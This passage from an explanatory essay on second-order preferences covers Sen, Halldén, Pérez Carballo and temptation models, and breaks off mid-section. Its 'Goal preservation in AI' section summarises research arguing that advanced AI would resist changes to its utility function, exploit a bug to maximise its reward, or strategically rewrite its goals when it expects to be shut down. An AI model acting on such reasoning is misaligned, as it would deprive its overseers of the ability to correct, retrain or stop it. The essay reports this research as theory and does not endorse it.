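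But he would not gain by changing his ordering alone. If his partner is selfish, he serves twenty years by acting on the other-regarding ordering, instead of ten. If his partner is other-regarding, he goes free by acting on the selfish ordering, instead of serving two years. So if he chose between these two orderings only for their effect on his own sentence, he would choose the selfish one, and the same dilemma would arise in the choice of orderings. The assurance ordering does better if each prisoner can tell which ordering the other has. Two prisoners with the assurance ordering can then stay silent together, and neither will stay silent if his partner is selfish. If they can't tell, Sen's meta-ranking needs the support of a moral reason or an agreement.

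Sen did not require a meta-ranking to be complete. Four outcomes have 24 possible orderings even without ties, and a prisoner may have views about only a few of them. He might rank both the assurance and the other-regarding orderings above the selfish one without being able to compare the first two with each other. He may fill such a gap by thinking more. But some gaps may be permanent, as when a person cannot say whether he would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda.

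*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) objects that Sen's second-order preference is technically a first-order preference over numbers, with higher numbers standing for more moral outcomes. This seems unfair to Sen, who defined it as a ranking of preference orderings. Numbers could represent that ranking without being the things ranked, just as a utility function can represent a preference for cigarettes. But Sen allowed a meta-ranking to express either a morality or the preferences a person would like to have. A person can judge an ordering morally best without wanting to have it, so anyone using the term needs to specify which sense they mean.

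### Halldén's distances in value

Neither Jeffrey's logic nor Sen's definition determines which preferences a person should prefer to have. Halldén proposed a rule in his 1980 book *The Foundations of Decision Logic*. As Ji restates it, the further apart two options are in value, the more it matters to prefer the better one.

Halldén's example is a man who likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, then gasoline. After brain surgery, he will be able to distinguish water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice, but not both. The surgeon asks which preference he would like to keep. Suppose the drinks have utilities of 100, 98, 90 and 0, in the order he ranks them. Water is 90 units better than gasoline, while orange juice is only 2 units better than grape juice, so by Halldén's rule he should keep his preference for water over gasoline.

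The order of the drinks alone does not determine these distances. Utilities of 100, 50, 2 and 0 would represent the same order, but would put the juices 50 units apart and water only 2 above gasoline. Halldén solved this problem with a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 work. The man chooses between two coin tosses. The first gives him water or grape juice, and the second orange juice or gasoline. With the original utilities, the first toss is worth (90 + 98) / 2 = 94 and the second (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. With the alternative utilities, the first is worth only 26 and the second still 50. If he chooses the first toss, as almost anyone would, the alternative utilities are wrong for him.

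In general, he prefers the first toss when

½u(water) + ½u(grape juice) > ½u(orange juice) + ½u(gasoline).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(water) − u(gasoline) > u(orange juice) − u(grape juice).

His choice between the tosses therefore shows which distance is greater, without anyone having to ask how strongly he feels. This method works only if he maximises expected utility. Someone who refuses every gamble that includes a terrible outcome would also choose the first toss, but his choice might reflect his attitude to risk more than the distances.

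Sahlin tested the connection in *Preference among preferences as a method for obtaining a higher ordered metric* (1981) by comparing the distances people revealed through preferences among preferences with those revealed through 50–50 gambles. Ji reports that the results supported Halldén's link between the two.

Halldén's rule cannot represent a person who dislikes his own preference. It ranks only preferences he already has, such as preferring water to gasoline and orange juice to grape juice. The smoker wants a preference he lacks, so the rule does not cover his wish.

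Extending the rule to preferences the smoker lacks does not help, because the distances come from his existing utilities, so his existing preference always scores highest. Suppose smoking is worth 3 to him and going without is worth 1. Preferring smoking scores 3 − 1 = 2, and preferring to go without scores 1 − 3 = −2. Ji points out that Halldén in effect assumes a person's preferences are already ideal. Ji's own model, which concerns choices from menus, measures distances on a separate ideal ranking. If the smoker's ideal ranking assigns 3 to going without and 1 to smoking, preferring to go without scores 2.

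### Rational integration

The American philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "rational integration" for consistency between a person's first- and second-order preferences. The smoker lacks it because he prefers smoking but wishes he preferred not to smoke. He could achieve it by losing either his preference for smoking or his wish to be rid of it, and consistency alone does not favour one change over the other.

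Stanovich thinks a third-order judgement can help to settle the conflict. *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces his example of John, a smoker who compares his wish to prefer not smoking with his preference for smoking. If John prefers the wish, his third-order judgement "ratifies" it, and he presumably comes under more pressure to change his habits. But he may instead prefer smoking more strongly than he prefers to have a different preference. He then fails to ratify the wish, may make no serious effort to stop, and may eventually lose the wish. Losing it would also make him rationally integrated, though he would still be a smoker.

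In Jeffrey's notation, the third-order preference W ≻ C compares having a wish with having the opposite attitude. John instead compares the strengths of a wish and a preference that he has at the same time. Halldén's distances supply these strengths, which an order alone does not. Suppose smoking is worth 2 units more to John than going without. If preferring to go without is worth 5 units more to him than preferring to smoke, he ratifies the wish, but if it is worth only 1 unit more, he does not. In principle, John could reveal these distances by choosing between coin tosses, if some of the prizes were pills that changed his preferences.

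Stanovich considers three levels a realistic limit for most people outside social matters, and he rejects the idea that the highest level is the true self. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of revising beliefs to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others. John can use his wish to criticise his preference for smoking, and can later use his other preferences to criticise the wish. No level of desire then needs final authority, but the preference John relies on at any point may itself be a bad one. Stanovich acknowledges that higher-order judgements can include harmful ideas, and a person could become perfectly consistent by bringing his other preferences into line with them.

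A person can also form a second-order preference without caring about the conflict it reveals. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive*, Stanovich traces the search for integration to what the philosopher David Velleman calls the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He suggests that this desire is stronger in some people than in others. If so, two smokers could have the same second-order preference, but only one might feel any need to resolve the conflict.

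### Hyperpreferences

A complete ranking of rankings quickly becomes too large to state as the number of options grows. A person can rank twelve options, but there are 479,001,600 possible rankings of them, even without ties. In *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025) therefore derive the ranking of rankings, which they call a hyperpreference, from the person's preferences over the options. Those preferences may be incomplete or intransitive, but the hyperpreference must be complete and transitive. Sen, by contrast, ranked orderings of outcomes, and his meta-ranking could be incomplete.

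In one example, a manager ranks three job candidates a ≻ b ≻ c, while a colleague thinks the right ranking is b ≻ c ≻ a. They agree on the order of b and c, but disagree on the order of a and b and of a and c. If the manager had ranked the candidates b ≻ a ≻ c, they would have disagreed only on the order of a and c.

Nana Noumi and colleagues derive the colleague's attitude to these rankings from three axioms:

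- *Disagreement aversion*: if one ranking's disagreements with her own are only some of another's, she prefers the first ranking. She therefore prefers b ≻ a ≻ c to the manager's actual choice.
- *Independence*: a given disagreement about two candidates counts the same whatever else the rankings disagree about. Her displeasure with a ranking is therefore a sum of separate amounts, one for each disagreement.
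- *Symmetry*: if she is indifferent between two candidates, or cannot compare them, she does not mind which of the two another ranking puts first.

The simplest measure that satisfies the axioms is the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. The manager's ranking is at distance 2 from the colleague's. Both b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a are at distance 1, because the first reverses only a and c, and the second reverses only b and c. The axioms allow some disagreements to count more than others, so the colleague can still prefer c ≻ b ≻ a to b ≻ a ≻ c if placing a above c bothers her more than placing c above b.

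The theory works better for a colleague judging a manager's ranking than for a smoker judging his own. A person's own ranking has no disagreements with itself, so disagreement aversion always puts it first. If the theory starts from the smoker's actual preferences, it implies that he would not want any others. To represent his wish for different preferences, it would have to start from the ranking he considers ideal.

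Ji (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, ranks whole rankings in a way that does start from an ideal. The method supposes that a person faces every possible pair of options with equal probability, and adds up the ideal values of what he would choose. Suppose the smoker's ideal values are 3 for going without, 2 for nicotine gum and 1 for smoking. The six strict rankings then have these totals:

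| Ranking | Smoking or gum | Smoking or going without | Gum or going without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going without ≻ gum ≻ smoking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gum ≻ going without ≻ smoking | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Going without ≻ smoking ≻ gum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Gum ≻ smoking ≻ going without | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Smoking ≻ going without ≻ gum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Smoking ≻ gum ≻ going without | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

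His present ranking comes last in the table, and he would welcome some partial changes to it. Ranking gum above smoking would raise his total from 4 to 5, and ranking going without above smoking as well would raise it to 7. Each pair he ranks the wrong way round reduces the total by the ideal distance between the two options, so the method combines Halldén's distances with a weighted count of disagreements. The method leaves open where the ideal values come from, and two smokers with different ideals could rank the six rankings quite differently.

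### What the smoker wants when he wants a preference

A formula such as N ≻ S does not specify what would have to change in the smoker to make it true. Ji defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it, so a smoker who never smoked again would have the preference he wanted, however much he craved cigarettes. Ji distinguishes this from wanting a different desire with the example of Amy, who finds the dishes undone. She may be upset because they are dirty, because her husband chose not to wash them, or because she knows he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. In the last case, a change in his behaviour would not give her what she wants.

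A person may also want a preference only for its effects. The man facing surgery has reason to keep his preference for water over gasoline, since without it he might drink the gasoline. If he chose at random between drinks he could not tell apart, losing that preference would leave him 45 units worse off on average when choosing between water and gasoline, while losing his preference between the juices would leave him 1 unit worse off when choosing between them. But if a nurse always handed him the better drink, he would lose nothing in either case. He might then rather keep the finer preference between the juices if he values choosing well for its own sake, because, Ji argues, people take little pride in avoiding an obviously bad option.

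The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes himself prefer useless accessories to help him sell them. After he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers why he acquired the preference and decides not to act on it. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine preference. One could also say that the salesman had a genuine preference and dropped it once it was no longer useful.

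The smoker's wish to change his preference might depend just as much on the effects of changing it. The formula (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N) is true even of a man who would lose all interest in changing if cigarettes became harmless.

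## Whether a rational agent can prefer to have different preferences

Halldén's rule and the theory of hyperpreferences both rank the smoker's actual preferences best when they start from those preferences. In "Rationality and Second-Order Preferences" (2018), the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo generalized this result, arguing that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences he actually has. He was objecting to Jeffrey, who had described Frankfurt's unwilling addict as someone who prefers not to have the preferences he has. If Pérez Carballo is right, no rational person can be in that state, and the addict's rejection of his craving needs another explanation.

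### Why present preferences favour themselves

Suppose a smoker values smoking at 1 and abstaining at 0. If he keeps this preference, he will smoke and get 1. If he came to prefer abstaining, he would abstain and be content with that. But he has to use his present values to decide whether to change, and by those values changing would get him 0 instead of 1.

This reasoning relies on four assumptions. The list is a reconstruction, and Pérez Carballo's own premises may differ from it.

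1. Whatever the smoker preferred, he would act on it.
2. His preference affects the world only through what he chooses.
3. Smoking has the same value whichever preference he holds, and so does abstaining.
4. He judges the results of having a preference by his present utility function.

Adding more options makes no difference. Let u be his present utility function and v any other. From a given menu, meaning a set of options to choose from, he picks the option with the highest u if he keeps his preferences and the option with the highest v if he changes them. Nothing on the menu has a higher u than the first of these, so

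u(his choice if he keeps u) ≥ u(his choice if he changes to v).

The same holds for every menu he might face, so it also holds on average, however likely each menu is. This is why Ji's method of scoring whole rankings needed a separate ideal ranking.

The inequality allows for ties. If the smoker is about to move to an island without tobacco, his preference will never affect what he does, and on these assumptions he should not care whether he keeps it. The same is true of an addict whose craving would make him take the drug whatever he preferred. A person strictly prefers to keep his current preferences only if he sees some chance that a change would lead him to choose something he now ranks lower.

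*Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (Macintosh 1993) defends the fourth assumption, which may seem short-sighted because the smoker knows he would be glad to abstain once he preferred abstaining. Macintosh gives the case of someone who wants to spend all his money on films but will wish at fifty that he had bought a house. If he treated the later preference as one he already had, he would prefer films to a house and a house to films, and he could not choose by such a ranking. He might instead weigh the strengths of the two preferences, but they belong to different utility scales, and comparing those is much like comparing two people's utilities.

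Macintosh still allows for prudence, which he defines as now preferring that one's later preferences be satisfied. The smoker may well be prudent in this sense. But then abstaining is worth more to him if he prefers to abstain, so its value depends on which preference he holds, and the third assumption is false.

### Outcomes that include the preference

Suppose, then, that the smoker cares about what he prefers as well as what he does, and gives the four possible combinations these utilities:

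| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking | 2 | 1 |
| He prefers abstaining | 0 | 3 |

A smoker now prefers smoking, which is worth 2 to him, to abstaining, which is worth 1. If he preferred abstaining, smoking would be worth 0 and abstaining would be worth 3. He would then abstain and get 3 instead of 2, so by his present utilities he would rather have that preference. In either case he acts on the preference he has. The example requires only that an act's value can depend on which preference accompanies it.

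Jeffrey's decision theory relies on the same kind of dependence. In the earlier illustration, smoking was worth 6 to the smoker, and going without was worth 0 if he preferred smoking and 10 if he preferred going without. Suppose instead that going without is worth g in both cases. With the same probabilities, preferring smoking has a utility of (0.75 × 6 + 0.15 × g) / 0.90 = 5 + g/6, and preferring to go without has a utility of g. The first is greater whenever g is less than 6, which is also when he prefers smoking. He therefore no longer wishes for a different preference when the value of going without doesn't depend on what he prefers.

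It is hard to see why rationality would forbid this dependence. People care about their own states of mind, and someone who would rather abstain gladly than grudgingly is not making a mistake. If Pérez Carballo's argument requires the third assumption, it applies only to people who care about their own preferences only as causes of action. The unwilling addict does not seem to be one of them.

A defender of the argument could reply that the table is not about the kind of preference the argument concerns. It contains a single ranking of four outcomes, and the smoker's preference between smoking and abstaining is just one feature of those outcomes, as the weather might be. This ranking stays the same if he comes to prefer abstaining, even though smoking scores higher in the top row and abstaining scores higher in the bottom row. The preference that changes is more like a taste. Someone who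 dislikes olives might wish he liked them because he is moving to Greece, and nobody would say that he is at odds with his own values.

The reply is partly right. The smoker's wish still counts as a second-order preference, because it ranks two preferences he could have, and the table explains how a rational person can have it. But the table does this by treating the wish as part of an ordinary ranking of outcomes, and the original argument applies again to that ranking. Suppose someone offers him a different set of utilities, in which smoking while preferring to smoke is worth 4 and the other values are unchanged. With those utilities he would remain a smoker, which is worth 2 on his present scale. With his present utilities he would try to change his taste, and success would be worth 3. So he prefers to keep his present ranking of the four outcomes.

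He could escape the argument again if he also cared which of these two rankings he had, but he would then have eight outcomes to rank, and the argument would apply to that ranking. At each stage he can want to replace some of his preferences, but not the whole ranking he uses to evaluate the replacement.

### Wanting a preference for its own sake

The four utilities in the table also have a simpler explanation. Give the smoker 1 point for abstaining, because it is healthier, and 2 points for doing whatever he prefers, because it spares him frustration. If he prefers smoking, he gets 2 for smoking and 1 for abstaining. If he prefers abstaining, he gets 0 for smoking and 3 for abstaining. These are the numbers in the table, but none of the points are for preferring abstinence itself, so this smoker wants the preference only because it would let him abstain without frustration.

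Another smoker might think it degrading to want cigarettes at all. We can represent his attitude by adding 1 point whenever he prefers to abstain, whether or not he smokes. The outcome in which he prefers to abstain and does so is now worth 4, and the one in which he prefers to abstain but smokes is worth 1. Both men would rather prefer to abstain, so the formula for a second-order preference is true of both.

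We can tell the two men apart by holding everything except their preferences constant. Suppose a ban ensures that neither man will smoke again, and a drug spares them any frustration. The first man gets 3 points whichever preference he has, so he no longer cares which he has. The second gets 3 if he still prefers smoking and 4 if he does not, so he still wants a different preference, and wants it for its own sake.

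The unwilling addict's second-order preference could be instrumental or non-instrumental. If he hates his craving because it is ruining his health, the preference is instrumental. Frankfurt's description, in which the addict wants a different desire to move him, fits both cases.

### Wanting a preference for its effects on others

Other people's reactions can also give someone a reason to want a new preference. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers to pay you a million dollars tonight if by then you want to drink a poison tomorrow that causes temporary nausea. You can collect the money without drinking the poison.

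Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the nausea is worth -5. If you acquire the want and act on it, you end up with 95. If you don't, you get nothing. None of these values depends on which preference you hold, and you judge them all by your original utility function. You should still prefer to have a different preference, because the second assumption is false here. Your preference affects the world directly, by earning the prize.

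Macintosh distinguishes this from the usual way one want leads to another. A student who wants to get into graduate school comes to want good grades because they will help her get in. In the poison case, the benefit comes from wanting to drink the poison, not from drinking it. Many people doubt that anyone could come to want something for this reason. Macintosh thinks a rational person's preferences would change automatically once he saw the advantage. If they didn't, he could change them by taking a pill, undergoing hypnotherapy or choosing different company.

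Macintosh proposes that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would be more likely to bring about what the first set ranks highly. Suppose you have none of his marbles and want as many as possible. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five, which would stop you from stealing more. If you refuse, you get none. Your desire for as many marbles as possible fails the test, because you would get more by giving it up.

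A rational agent may also prefer to have a different disposition because it would win others' trust. If Sen's prisoners could see each other's preference orderings, a selfish prisoner might have a selfish reason to adopt the assurance ordering.

In a harder version of the marbles case, Macintosh will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and he will then force them on you. This is still better than getting none by your present preferences, but you would be choosing a future in which you get something you hate. Macintosh first grants that there seems to be no reason to favour either set of preferences, then argues that you can choose only on the basis of the preferences you have now, and those favour the change.

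To defend this, he distinguishes between a preference being satisfied and the person benefiting from its satisfaction. A preference is satisfied when the preferred thing happens, even if the person no longer has the preference. People buy life insurance because they want their families to be secure after they die, and this is rational even though they will not be there to want or enjoy that security. Similarly, your desire for marbles could be satisfied after you had stopped wanting them.

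The comparison is less convincing for a desire like the smoker's. He wants to enjoy a cigarette, so a carton that arrives after he has lost the taste for tobacco does not give him what he wanted. Macintosh accepts that some preferences, like this one, are for having a thing while still wanting it. Giving up such a preference cannot help to satisfy it, though it may help to satisfy other preferences.

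A large enough change in preferences might also leave someone else in your place. Macintosh imagines Christ, who wants to minimise harm, facing an empire that will attack unless he is willing to retaliate. He can prevent all harm by acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. Macintosh holds that Christ would survive this change as the same person because he makes it by reasoning from his original values, but that he might not survive if someone rewired his brain against his will. But either change could give him the same values, and it is hard to believe that how he acquired them is enough to decide whether he is still Christ.

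### Other descriptions of the unwilling addict

Pérez Carballo rejected Jeffrey's description of the unwilling addict, so he closed by considering other ways to think about the case. Any alternative has to explain how the addict can reject his craving without preferring, all things considered, to have different preferences. Two later discussions of second-order desires suggest possible explanations. One divides first-order desires into two kinds, and the other separates what moves a person from what he approves of.

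Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, distinguishes deliberative desires, which people form by reflecting on what is good, from spontaneous desires, which they simply have. He argues that anyone who wants a desire for its own sake already has a deliberative desire with the same object. His example is Jill, a smoker who wants to desire not to smoke. She knows that only refraining would satisfy the desire she wants, and she does not want that desire as a means to something else. Senderowicz thinks she must therefore regard refraining as good. Since a rational person is moved towards what she regards as good, he concludes that Jill already has a deliberative desire to refrain.

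Senderowicz argues that a rational person must have the desires she wants to have, which is almost the reverse of Pérez Carballo's conclusion that she must prefer the preferences she has. This connection between wanting a desire and having it holds only for a person's own desires. For example, Jill can want her husband Ben to desire not to smoke even if Ben has no such desire.

Senderowicz compares denying the connection to wanting to drink water, knowing that it contains hydrogen, but not wanting to drink anything that contains hydrogen. The analogy is weak because a person can have a desire without satisfying it, but can't drink water without drinking something that contains hydrogen. A man might admire ambition and want to be ambitious for its own sake, while not caring about the promotions he would then pursue. Senderowicz's argument works better for Jill, who presumably wants the desire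 because she approves of its aim.

His distinction still helps describe the addict. Senderowicz considers Jane, who loves her husband but is no longer attracted to him and wishes she were. She lacks the spontaneous desire, but she would be motivated to take a harmless drug that could restore it, and Senderowicz treats this as a sign that she has the deliberative desire. The addict may similarly have a deliberative desire to abstain and a spontaneous craving for his drug. Both are first-order desires, and he can have both without preferring to have different preferences. This makes the account similar to Watson's, in which a person's values conflict with his appetites.

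In *Akrasia and the Desire to Become Someone Else*, González de Prado keeps the second-order desire but separates what a person approves of from what motivates him. One of his examples is someone who judges that he ought to be vegetarian but cannot bring himself to do it. The judgement can still motivate him to attend events about vegetarianism or look into conditions on farms, in the hope of becoming someone directly motivated by the reasons against eating meat. On this view, a person who acts against his better judgement has his present motives but approves of the motives of the person he wants to be.

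The argument that a rational agent prefers to keep his present preferences uses one utility function both to predict what he will do and to judge the result. It fails if the function that predicts his choices differs from the one he uses to judge them. Suppose an addict's choices follow a function that gives taking the drug 1 and abstaining 0, but he judges outcomes by a function that gives the reverse. If his motives stay as they are, he will take the drug, which he judges to be worth 0. If they changed to match his judgment, he would abstain, which he judges to be worth 1, so he wants them to change.

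González de Prado accepts that such a person is irrational for failing to respond to what he himself regards as good reasons. This account is therefore compatible with Pérez Carballo's conclusion, which concerns only agents who are at least minimally rational. Whether the addict prefers to have different preferences depends largely on what "preference" means. If his preferences are whatever moves him to act, he prefers the drug and wishes he did not. If they are his overall judgements about what is better, he already prefers to abstain and objects only to the craving that overrides that preference.

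### Goal preservation in AI

A similar argument appears in AI theory. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Like the smoker, the robot judges the change by its present utility function.

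In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the argument by letting an agent choose its next utility function along with each action. They describe a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. If the agent evaluates the future by whatever utility function it will have then, the replacement looks perfect. If it uses its current function and foresees that it would stop trying to win after the change, it leaves the function alone.

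*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds a third condition to foresight and the use of the current utility function: that function must not endorse the change. Everitt and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that utility depends on what the agent does and observes, and not on which utility function it has. The assumption does not hold in the smoker's table of four outcomes. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives an extreme exception of this kind, a system whose utility is the total future time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system can best maximise its utility by changing the stored function.

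An AI system could also have reasons like those in Macintosh's cases. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a system that cares only about making paperclips and expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would not believe it, since it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires the same weight as paperclips, and expects to make more paperclips as a result. This works only if the programmers can at least partly observe the change.

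An agent may fail to keep its goals even when its utility function favours keeping them. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that always choose the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers agents that choose imperfectly, and concludes that self-modification can make their alignment deteriorate exponentially, whereas limited knowledge alone does not have this effect. Such an agent could end up with goals that its original utility function ranks very low.

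## How choices and reports can show a second-order preference

A smoker who buys a packet of cigarettes shows that he prefers smoking, but not whether he is content with that preference. In 1984 the economist Albert Hirschman described why this makes second-order preferences hard to observe. If a person always acts in line with his second-order preference, it explains nothing that his first-order preference doesn't already explain. If he never acts on it, his choices give no evidence of it, and an observer may doubt that it exists.

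Hirschman thought that only a change in behaviour is firm evidence of a second-order preference. A smoker who wishes for years that he did not want to smoke, and then stops, has presumably acted on his wish. But people also stop because cigarettes become expensive or they lose the taste for them, and many who sincerely want to change never do. Economists have therefore also looked for evidence in people's choices about which options to have, and in what people say about their preferences.

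### Paying to remove an option

Someone who is never tempted has no reason to have an option taken away, since she can ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled a person who is tempted. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime, so she may choose a vegetarian restaurant.

The model gives each option two numbers. The commitment utility u measures how much she values a meal when it is the only one available, and the temptation utility t measures how strongly it tempts her. (Gul and Pesendorfer write v for t.) The value of a menu A is

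U(A) = max [u(x) + t(x)] − max t(y),

where x and y can each be any option on A. At lunchtime she chooses the meal with the highest u + t. The cost of self-control is the temptation utility of the most tempting meal minus that of the meal she eats.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and t = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and t = 5. If both are on the menu, she eats the vegetarian dish, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5. This menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her, while a menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, so she would give up to 5 units to have the hamburger removed, even though she would not eat it. If the hamburger had t = 8 instead, she would give in and eat it. The menu would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger, and she would give up to 6 units to have the hamburger removed.

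The model's main new assumption is an axiom called Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. This means only the most tempting option matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could work differently. For example, a hamburger and a cake together might wear a person down more than either would alone.

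Paying to remove an option is not enough to show a second-order preference. A smoker who swears on Sunday to stop on Monday may throw away his cigarettes because he expects his ranking to change overnight. Gul and Pesendorfer note that when temptation always wins, their model predicts the same behaviour as the older theory of changing preferences. The diner who resists the hamburger is harder to explain this way, because someone who only wanted to prevent a lapse would gain nothing by removing a meal she was certain to refuse. But she may not be certain, and may be paying for a kind of insurance. She may also find the craving unpleasant, like a noisy table, without minding that she is someone who wants hamburgers. Both u and t rank meals, not preferences.

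Self-control is also hard to observe outside a laboratory, because people who ask for a smaller menu usually get it, and nobody finds out whether they would have resisted the larger one. *Information and Temptation* (2023) measured preferences over menus of information in an experiment. Participants decided whether to claim a bonus payment, then learned that they would be offered information on whether their decision had reduced a donation to charity. The information could not help them make any further decision, so those who avoided it were not just avoiding another choice. Almost half had strict preferences over menus implying that they were tempted by information they did not want. Only a small share of this group made choices that were inconsistent over time, which suggests that most were not simply guarding against a change of mind. They may have wished that they were less curious, but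 they could equally have been content to be both curious and afraid of the answer.

### Removing the better option

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a diner with the opposite problem. Suppose she would enjoy the hamburger more but thinks she ought to prefer the vegetarian dish. As the only meal available, the hamburger is worth 10 to her and the vegetarian dish is worth 4. Here t measures her approval, which is 5 for the vegetarian dish and 0 for the hamburger. If both are on the menu, she eats the hamburger, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5. That menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5, while a menu with only the hamburger is worth 10. She would therefore pay to have the vegetarian dish removed, so that she could eat her hamburger without guilt.

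The numbers are the same as before, but this diner pays to avoid the option she approves of. People who cross the road to avoid a charity collector may be doing something similar. Her behaviour is better evidence of a second-order preference than the first diner's, because it suggests she is uncomfortable with what her choice would reveal about her preferences. The evidence is still not conclusive, since she might only feel sorry for the cow.

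### Ji's theory of the act of choosing

Ji develops a general theory of this kind of discomfort. An act of choosing is a pair (x, A), where x is the option chosen from the menu A. The pair (coffee, {coffee, beer}) stands for preferring coffee to beer. Ji calls (coffee, {coffee}) a vacuous choice, because the drinker has no alternative to give up and his preferences make no difference. Either the chooser or someone else, such as his mother, may judge the choice.

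The value of an act of choosing is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v is the judge's ideal ranking, meaning what she thinks the chooser should prefer. She judges a choice from menu A against the reference option r(A), which can be the best option on the menu, the worst, or something in between.

Take an alcoholic who thinks that he should prefer coffee to beer, and let v be 1 for coffee and 0 for beer. The value he places on his own choice depends on the reference option:

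| His choice | Coffee as reference | Beer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, when he could have had beer | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Beer, when he could have had coffee | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Either drink, with no alternative | 0 | 0 |

Ji interprets negative values as guilt or disappointment and positive values as pride. If the drinker's standard is the best option available, he meets it by choosing coffee and falls short by choosing beer, so he can feel guilt but never pride. Ji calls this attitude pure paternalism, and a drinker who has it never gains by having a choice. If his standard is the worst option, he meets it by choosing beer and exceeds it by choosing coffee, so he can feel pride but never guilt. Ji calls this attitude pure libertarianism, and a drinker who has it never loses by having a choice.

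The formula depends on an axiom that Ji calls Relativity, which says that for any two menus A and B, there is an option x on A and an option y on B such that (x, A) and (y, B) are equally good. Ji's menus include lotteries between their options, so there are always intermediate choices to compare. The idea behind the axiom is that a person can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. Suppose an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The first candidate made the choice she was looking for by taking the most money available, even though the second ended up with more.

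If Relativity were false, every choice from some menu would be better than every choice from another. The judge would then be responding to what was on the menus rather than to what the chooser preferred. Relativity also implies that all vacuous choices are equally good, which is why the last row of the table contains only zeros, even though the drinker approves of coffee and not of beer.

Relativity guarantees that every menu A has an option r(A) whose choice is exactly as good as a vacuous one. To compare (x, A) with (y, B), Ji imagines two plans that each depend on a coin toss. In both plans, heads means choosing from A and tails means choosing from B. The first plan chooses x from A and r(B) from B, and the second chooses r(A) from A and y from B. Choosing r(A) from A is exactly as good as choosing r(B) from B, so the first plan is better exactly when (x, A) is better than (y, B). But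 the plans also involve the same menus with the same probabilities, so the judge can compare them by the ideal value of what is chosen. As with Halldén's coin tosses, this amounts to comparing distances in value, and the first plan is better when

v(x) − v(r(A)) > v(y) − v(r(B)).

The distances are now between each choice and the reference option on its menu, as in Ji's formula.

The reference option can change which choices a person rewards. In one of Ji's examples, a parent assigns an ideal value of 10 to homework, 2 to playing outside and 0 to watching television. Bob can do homework or watch television, and does homework 55 per cent of the time, so his choice has an average ideal value of 5.5. Cindy plays outside, in one case when she could have watched television instead and in the other when she had no alternative.

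| Parent's reference | Bob | Cindy, with a choice | Cindy, without a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway between best and worst | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst option | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |

A parent who compares each child's choice with the best option available rewards Cindy in both cases, and one who compares it with the worst rewards Bob in both. If the parent's reference is halfway between the best and worst options, the parent rewards Cindy if she turned down television, but Bob if she did not have the chance to watch it. The parent's ideal ranking is the same throughout, so an observer could learn about the reference by seeing whom the parent rewards.

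### Why one menu is not enough

If the menu never changes, v(r(A)) is a constant, and subtracting it from the value of every option leaves their order unchanged. The drinker therefore ranks his choices as v ranks the drinks. On the menu of coffee and beer, coffee is 1 unit better than beer whether he is prone to guilt or to pride, and it would also be 1 unit better for someone who just liked coffee more. An observer therefore can't tell the second-order preference from an ordinary preference for coffee.

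Ji uses this result to criticise earlier work, including Jeffrey's, for discussing a smoker who only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining. Ji concludes that second-order preferences are "practically absent" when the choice situation does not change. Such choices give practically no evidence of a second-order preference, but the preference can still exist. Jeffrey's smoker can wish he preferred to abstain even if he faces the same two options every day. That wish fails to count as a second-order preference only if such preferences are defined by their effects on the value of choosing, as Ji defines them.

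A second menu, with coffee but no beer, can supply the missing evidence. Suppose the drinker values choosing coffee over beer more than getting coffee when there is no beer. He drinks the same coffee in both cases, so the difference must come from turning down the beer. Being proud of the choice would explain this, and so would wanting to impress the people at his table.

### Caring about the drink as well

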